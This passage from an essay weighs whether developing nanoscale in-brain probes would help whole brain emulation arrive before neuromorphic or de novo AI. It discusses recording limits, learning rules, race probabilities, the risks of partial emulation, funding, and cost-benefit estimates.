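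The number of devices depends on how many neurons each can tell apart. An electrode picks up spikes from neurons up to about 130 micrometres away, but the signals overlap. Dividing the 40 milliwatts among the devices gives each one's allowance:

| Neurons each device can tell apart | Devices needed | Power per device (billionths of a watt) |
|---|---|---|
| Every neuron in range | 130,000 | 300 |
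| About 100, near the theoretical limit | 750,000 | 53 |
| About 10, optimistic for 2013 software | 7.5 million | 5 |
| One | 75 million | 0.5 |

For comparison, Dean, Ahanonu and colleagues, including Eth, set a target of less than 10 billionths of a watt for a cell-sized recording chip in *On the Technology Prospects and Investment Opportunities for Scalable Neuroscience* (2013). A chip that used the full 10 billionths would fit the first two rows of the table but not the others.

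Space is just as limited. With one device per neuron, cubes 10 micrometres wide would take up about 18% of a mouse's brain. To stay under 1%, they would have to be less than 4 micrometres wide. This is a good reason to make probes very small, but small probes still have to send their data out of the brain. Marblestone and colleagues found that radio would use too much power, while infrared light or ultrasound might work. They also thought electronics would have to become 100 to 1,000 times more efficient. These were all first approximations, and the real heat limit may be higher.

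Recording has improved a lot since, but it is still far from covering a whole mammal's brain. Schons estimates that the best recordings today capture around a million data points a second, while a whole mouse brain would require 14 billion and a human brain 17.2 trillion. In *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021), Urai, Doiron and colleagues extrapolated from past growth to estimate that whole-brain recording in mice was 20 to 100 years away. Even in the worm, the best recordings capture about half the neurons, and fewer than a third when the worm can move freely.

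If emulation requires recording every neuron in a human brain, along with many chemical signals at each, it is probably so far away that better probes won't make it arrive before other routes to general AI. If a sample of neurons is enough, the heat and space limits matter much less, but so does the advantage of Eth's probes over the tools neuroscientists already have. Eth's case is strongest if only a small device in a living brain could measure something important, even in a sample.

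### How neurons learn

That something may be long-term learning. djbinder thinks scientists already have a good grasp of how a neuron responds over milliseconds. But synapses also strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and the brain forms and removes them over days and weeks. Most brain models leave these changes out. An emulation without them might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it couldn't form new memories. djbinder calls the rules for long-term change "the critical uncertainty" in emulation. The evidence from drugs and sleep suggests that small errors in these rules could matter a great deal.

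To learn these rules directly, scientists would have to follow particular synapses in an intact brain for hours or days, in molecular detail. Microscopes with enough resolution destroy the tissue, so scientists can image each synapse only once. They can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but the conditions are artificial. A probe that could sit beside a synapse for a week and measure its chemistry would avoid both problems, and such probes would be useful even if they were not in every neuron.

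djbinder proposes other ways of getting the data. Technicians could grow neurons of a known type in a dish, stimulate them, wait, and then preserve them and measure their molecules. Each measurement would destroy the neuron, but different neurons could be preserved at different times. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5–10 billion. Scientists could also simulate the molecules in a small part of a neuron. That would show every step, but with current methods each simulated measurement would cost between $20,000 and $2 million, compared with $30–100 for a real one.

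The dish experiments are open to Eth's objection that neurons may behave differently in a living brain. Simulations would still have to be checked against real neurons, ideally in vivo. Scientists could perhaps get around both problems by using cheap dish experiments to find candidate rules, then testing those rules on a much smaller number of synapses in living animals. Whether existing sensors would be good enough for those tests depends on how many molecules matter and how much the rules vary with the surroundings. Nobody knows either yet, and according to djbinder nobody has tried to learn the full set of rules for even one type of neuron.

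## Whether better probes would help emulation more than neuromorphic AI, and what to fund

A probe that could measure how synapses change over days would remove one of the biggest obstacles to emulation. But the same measurements could also help people build neuromorphic AI by showing how the brain learns. So even if emulation needs the probes more, the probes could still lead to neuromorphic AI first.

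### The race argument

Eth expects probes to speed up neuromorphic AI less than emulation but more than de novo AI, so they might lead to neuromorphic AI arriving first instead of de novo AI. But he argues that emulation and neuromorphic AI have so much in common that they would probably arrive close together, leaving aside any help one might give in building the other. De novo AI is so different that it is more likely to come well before or well after them. A change of a few years is more likely to affect which technology comes first if they would otherwise arrive close together. Probes should therefore be more likely to make emulation arrive first instead of neuromorphic AI than to make neuromorphic AI arrive first instead of de novo AI.

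The weak point is the assumption that better probes would speed up emulation more than neuromorphic AI. That doesn't follow from the fact that emulation needs probes. Suppose emulation also needs ten other difficult advances, while neuromorphic AI needs only one good idea about how the cortex learns. Probes might then bring neuromorphic AI forward by a decade and emulation by only a year, because emulation would still need the other advances.

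An example with invented numbers shows how the race argument works when its assumptions hold. Let emulation's lag behind neuromorphic AI follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5 years and a standard deviation of 5. Let de novo AI's lag behind neuromorphic AI have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 20, and treat the two lags as independent. (This is a simplification, since a delay to neuromorphic AI would shorten both.) Neuromorphic AI comes first only if both lags are positive. Writing Φ for the standard normal cumulative probability, the chance of this is

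*Φ(5/5) × Φ(0/20) = 0.841 × 0.500 = 42.1%*.

Now suppose probes cut emulation's lag by 2 years and add 2 years to de novo AI's. The chance becomes

*Φ(3/5) × Φ(2/20) = 0.726 × 0.540 = 39.2%*.

Emulation's chance of coming first rises from about 9% to 16%, and de novo AI's falls from about 49% to 44%. This is the pattern Eth wants. Other invented cases turn out differently:

| Case | Neuromorphic AI first, without probes | Neuromorphic AI first, with probes |
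|---|---|---|
| Emulation 5 years behind on average | 42.1% | 39.2% |
| Emulation 15 years behind on average | 49.9% | 53.7% |
| Emulation 5 years behind, but probes speed up both brain-based routes by 2 years | 42.1% | 45.4% |
| Emulation 5 years behind, with de novo AI 20 years ahead (standard deviation 10) | 1.9% | 2.6% |

If emulation is 15 years behind, a 2-year gain almost never lets it win, so the probes mainly help neuromorphic AI beat de novo AI. With the other numbers unchanged from the first case, the probes stop helping once emulation is about seven and a half years behind. The argument therefore works only if the two brain-based routes would finish close together, and Eth's only evidence for this is that the routes resemble each other. But two projects can share most of their early work and still finish decades apart if one has to get far more details right.

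### Where the race stands

As of December 2026, de novo AI is far ahead of whole brain emulation. In *Lena, or the road not taken*, Belkin (2026) compares current AI with the uploaded workers of science fiction and finds that AI already matches or exceeds them at many of their jobs, including software development and translation. No one can upload a person. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the most advanced simulation of a whole animal is of a roundworm, which can move in basic ways but can't learn and doesn't copy any individual worm.

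Schons guesses that a convincing mouse emulation might arrive in the 2030s and cost about $1 billion, and that a human one might follow by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions. This assumes that scientists first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, has a later median estimate for the technology, 2064.

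Even the late 2040s may be too early for what Eth has in mind. djbinder points out that Schons seems to be describing a generic human brain without long-term learning, so a project could meet this forecast without producing the faithful copy of a person that Eth wants.

djbinder expects general AI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. Emulation would then come afterwards, with AI doing much of the research. But growing neurons, testing the method on mice and scanning a human brain would still take time. djbinder thinks the whole process would take about six months if nearly everything went right, and more likely over a year.

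If this is right, probes are unlikely to change which kind of general AI comes first. The last row of the table roughly estimates how small their effect might be. Which of the two brain-based routes arrives first matters mainly if de novo AI stalls or governments agree to halt it. A halt would give emulation time to catch up, but also neuromorphic AI.

### Partial brain emulations

Bostrom worried that emulation research would spill over into neuromorphic AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* generalizes this objection to partial brain emulations, which are programs that reproduce some of what makes the brain powerful without reproducing a person. A partial emulation could be as simple as an accurate long-term simulation of one neuron, and wouldn't need to talk or think.

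Some parts of the brain are much harder to reach, measure and model than others, so scientists will probably learn to model some parts years before the rest. An AI developer can use those models without waiting for the others, and fill the gaps with machine learning. Finding something that does a missing part's job is much easier than finding out how the human brain does it, so the result could have the brain's abilities without its values. On this view, getting anywhere between 5% and 95% of the way to emulation is harmful, and most projects that make real progress will end up in that range.

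The ways a project might try to avoid this all have problems. It could keep its results secret, but it would have to keep them secret for many years while employing many specialists. It could copy only the brain's fast electrical signals and ignore the rules for long-term learning, but then its emulated person might behave normally for only about 30 seconds, which would be of little use to anyone who already has a language model.

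One commenter replied that AI companies are making rapid progress anyway, so whatever they took from emulation research would hardly matter. The person who raised the objection answered that people want emulations because they expect them to have some decisive ability that AI still lacks, and a project that put this ability into a computer would also make it available to AI developers. This is a good answer if the ability is something like learning from very few examples. It is less convincing if people mainly want emulations because they could trust them. An emulation of a decent and careful person could be valuable without being cleverer than the AI, and a developer who managed to copy that decency would benefit everyone.

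Another commenter agreed that a project to emulate people would probably do harm, but made an exception for some work on connectomes. This commenter thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, which scientists have already studied in thousands of small samples, so a map of the whole brain would add little to their understanding of it. Because the map is a snapshot, it might show what an animal knows but would show much less about how the animal learns.

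In this account, human motives come largely from other parts of the brain, such as the hypothalamus. These parts contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, with functions as specific as tracking loneliness. Scientists work out about ten groups a year, so at the present rate finishing would take centuries. They could use a connectome to choose which groups to study first. The commenter hopes this would help people give AI good motives. AI companies have little reason to do this work, because they can build a powerful AI without knowing how compassion works.

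The person who raised the objection was only slightly persuaded, partly because a map of the whole brain includes the cortex. The disagreement also depends on people's goals. Those who mainly want to delay general AI will dislike almost any research that reveals how the brain works, while those who expect general AI to arrive regardless will accept a small risk of speeding it up for a better chance of making it safe.

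In vivo probes can record learning as it happens. This is the best reason to think emulation needs them, but it also makes them riskier than a connectome. Probes in the cortex would measure the algorithm that both sides of this exchange would prefer AI developers not to have, while probes in the hypothalamus could show how motives form and change.

It therefore matters how deep the probes can go. Light microscopes can't see far into a living brain, so scientists who rely on them mostly study the cortex. Nanoscale probes that spread through the whole brain could reach the deeper structures, which would greatly help research on motives. But a probe that works in the hypothalamus would probably work in the cortex too, and its inventors would have little control over where other people used it.

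### Speeding up safeguards

Eth thinks speeding up a safeguard technology is wiser than slowing down the risky technology it is paired with. Far more people work on neuroscience than on nanoscale probes, so one more person makes a proportionally bigger difference to probes. People with a stake in the risky technology would resist a slowdown, and campaigning for one could lead researchers to dismiss all talk of safety as alarmist. If only the most careful researchers held back, they would leave the work to the least careful, who might continue it in secret.

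These are sensible reasons to support a safeguard, but it is doubtful that probes are one, since they may also help neuromorphic AI. Eth also doesn't estimate what the probes would cost or how much time a given amount of money would save. Funding may go further in a field with few people, but the field may be small because progress is very hard.

Some of this work was well funded. Eth notes that using nanotechnology to map brain activity was central to the BRAIN Initiative, a multi-billion-dollar US government research programme. When he calls probes neglected, he means neglected by people who work on AI safety.

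Some of those people had already considered whether to promote emulation. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reports an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer route to general AI.

Participants in a two-day workshop after the 2011 summit nevertheless advised against speeding up the technology for emulation, even though they gave humanity only about a 14% chance of a good outcome if de novo AI came first. Their main reason was that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner, which they thought was probably worse.

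A reader of the workshop's summary noticed that the same reasoning counts against speeding up de novo AI, and a member of the institute that published the summary agreed. The reader also interpreted the advice as allowing that particular topics within emulation research might still be worth speeding up. Eth's probes are one such topic, so the workshop doesn't rule them out, but he would have to show that they don't bring dangerous AI much closer. 80,000 Hours was similarly cautious in 2022, favouring research on how to govern emulation over efforts to build it sooner.

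### What $100 million might buy

djbinder has tried to put numbers on both the harm and the benefit of investing $100 million in emulation before general AI arrives. The estimates are for emulation research as a whole and not for probes, and most of the inputs are guesses.

To estimate the harm, djbinder assumes that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of AI progress and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying these gives 0.21% of a year, so the investment would bring general AI forward by about 0.8 days, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 4 days. The 3% is low because neuroscience seems to have contributed almost nothing to AI in the last five years.

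This is an average, and it does little to answer the worry about partial emulations. The objection's author accepts that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far, but thinks this is because neuroscientists haven't yet got far in emulating the brain. A project that worked out the brain's learning rules could have a much larger effect than its share of the budget suggests.

For the benefit, djbinder considers a world in which governments halt AI development after general AI arrives, while researchers spend 12 months building emulations. The $100 million would make the emulations ready about 0.3 months sooner. That helps only if the halt would otherwise have collapsed during those 0.3 months. If the halt has a constant risk *h* of collapsing each month, the chance of this is

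*e^(−12h) × (1 − e^(−0.3h))*.

The chance is highest, at about 0.9%, when *h* is about one in twelve. djbinder uses 0.3%, because the halt is unlikely to be exactly that fragile. There is a 10% chance that emulations would be useful and, if they would be, a 10% chance that the world would agree to a halt. In that case, having emulations in time would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Altogether, the $100 million lowers the risk by about 3 in a million.

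Smaller investments look better per dollar. djbinder estimates that $10 million would save half as much time as $100 million and might be worth spending, while $1 billion would save only about 0.5 months. The field is too small to absorb large sums quickly, and much of what researchers learned would be obsolete once general AI could do the research.

djbinder calls the loss of a day negligible, but the benefit is so small that a day could outweigh it. Suppose, for illustration, that an extra year to prepare for general AI would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Losing 0.8 days would then raise the risk by about 22 in a million, which is seven times the estimated benefit. The benefit would be larger if a halt were more likely, or if emulations were more likely to be useful. Raising both of those chances from 10% to 30% would multiply it by nine and make it slightly larger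 than the harm. With numbers this uncertain, nobody can be confident that the investment would do more good than harm, and the workshop's concern about time still looks reasonable.

### Who is paying for it

Very little money goes to emulation itself, in the low tens of millions of dollars a year by djbinder's estimate. Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people working on it worldwide. Devcon's *Neurons to Networks*, a short conference talk, describes the Foresight Institute as a pioneer in supporting the field through fellowships, prizes and grants.

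Much more money is going to people who want to learn from the brain to build AI. Astera (2025), a research institute, committed more than $600 million over ten years to a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, who is known for her work on how the brain recognises faces. Her team will record from large numbers of neurons, work out the code they use, and test it by writing activity back into the brain. Astera's *Understanding and engineering consciousness* describes a plan to read and write the activity of single neurons over long periods, eventually in people. The institute intends to publish its data, methods and technology as it goes.

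In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) commits over $1 billion over the next decade to brain-inspired AI, which his institute will develop in close connection with Tsao's research. Commercial investors are reportedly funding brain-inspired AI too. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a company that wants to use ideas from the brain to build AI that needs much less power.

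In Eth's terms, both organisations are trying to build neuromorphic AI. McCaleb presents this as a way to make AI safer, because systems that work more like the brain might be easier to align with how people think. Eth and Bostrom expect the opposite from a system that borrows only some of the brain's principles. If they are right, better recording tools are going straight to the developers of neuromorphic AI, which is the outcome Eth hoped to avoid. If McCaleb is right, it matters much less whether emulation arrives before neuromorphic AI.

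Someone who accepts Eth's ranking of the three routes should therefore be wary of funding general-purpose probes. Research on the deeper brain structures behind human motives, including work on probes designed for those structures, looks like a better use of the money. This research would be useful whichever route comes first, and it would help AI developers less than studies of how the cortex learns would.

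### Other reasons to want probes

Eth also gives two reasons, independent of emulation, for developing probes. Probes might let people enhance their abilities, which could make mistakes in aligning AI less likely. They might also improve brain-computer interfaces, which would help with proposals to make AI safe by having it act as an extension of a person.

These benefits would have to arrive before general AI to help with it. On djbinder's timeline, that leaves perhaps 5 to 10 years to invent the probes, test them in people and adapt them to make healthy people more capable. Enhanced people might be better at building dangerous AI as well as safe AI. The person who raised the partial-emulation objection would still accept some extra access to the brain if interfaces offered a good way to raise human intelligence, but doesn't see how they would.

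The medical case for better probes is much easier to make. Astera estimates that brain disorders in the United States cost over $1.5 trillion a year, and hopes that better interfaces will restore lost sight and movement and help treat conditions such as depression. That could justify a lot of spending on probes, but medical funders can compare that spending with other medical research without deciding which kind of AI should come first.
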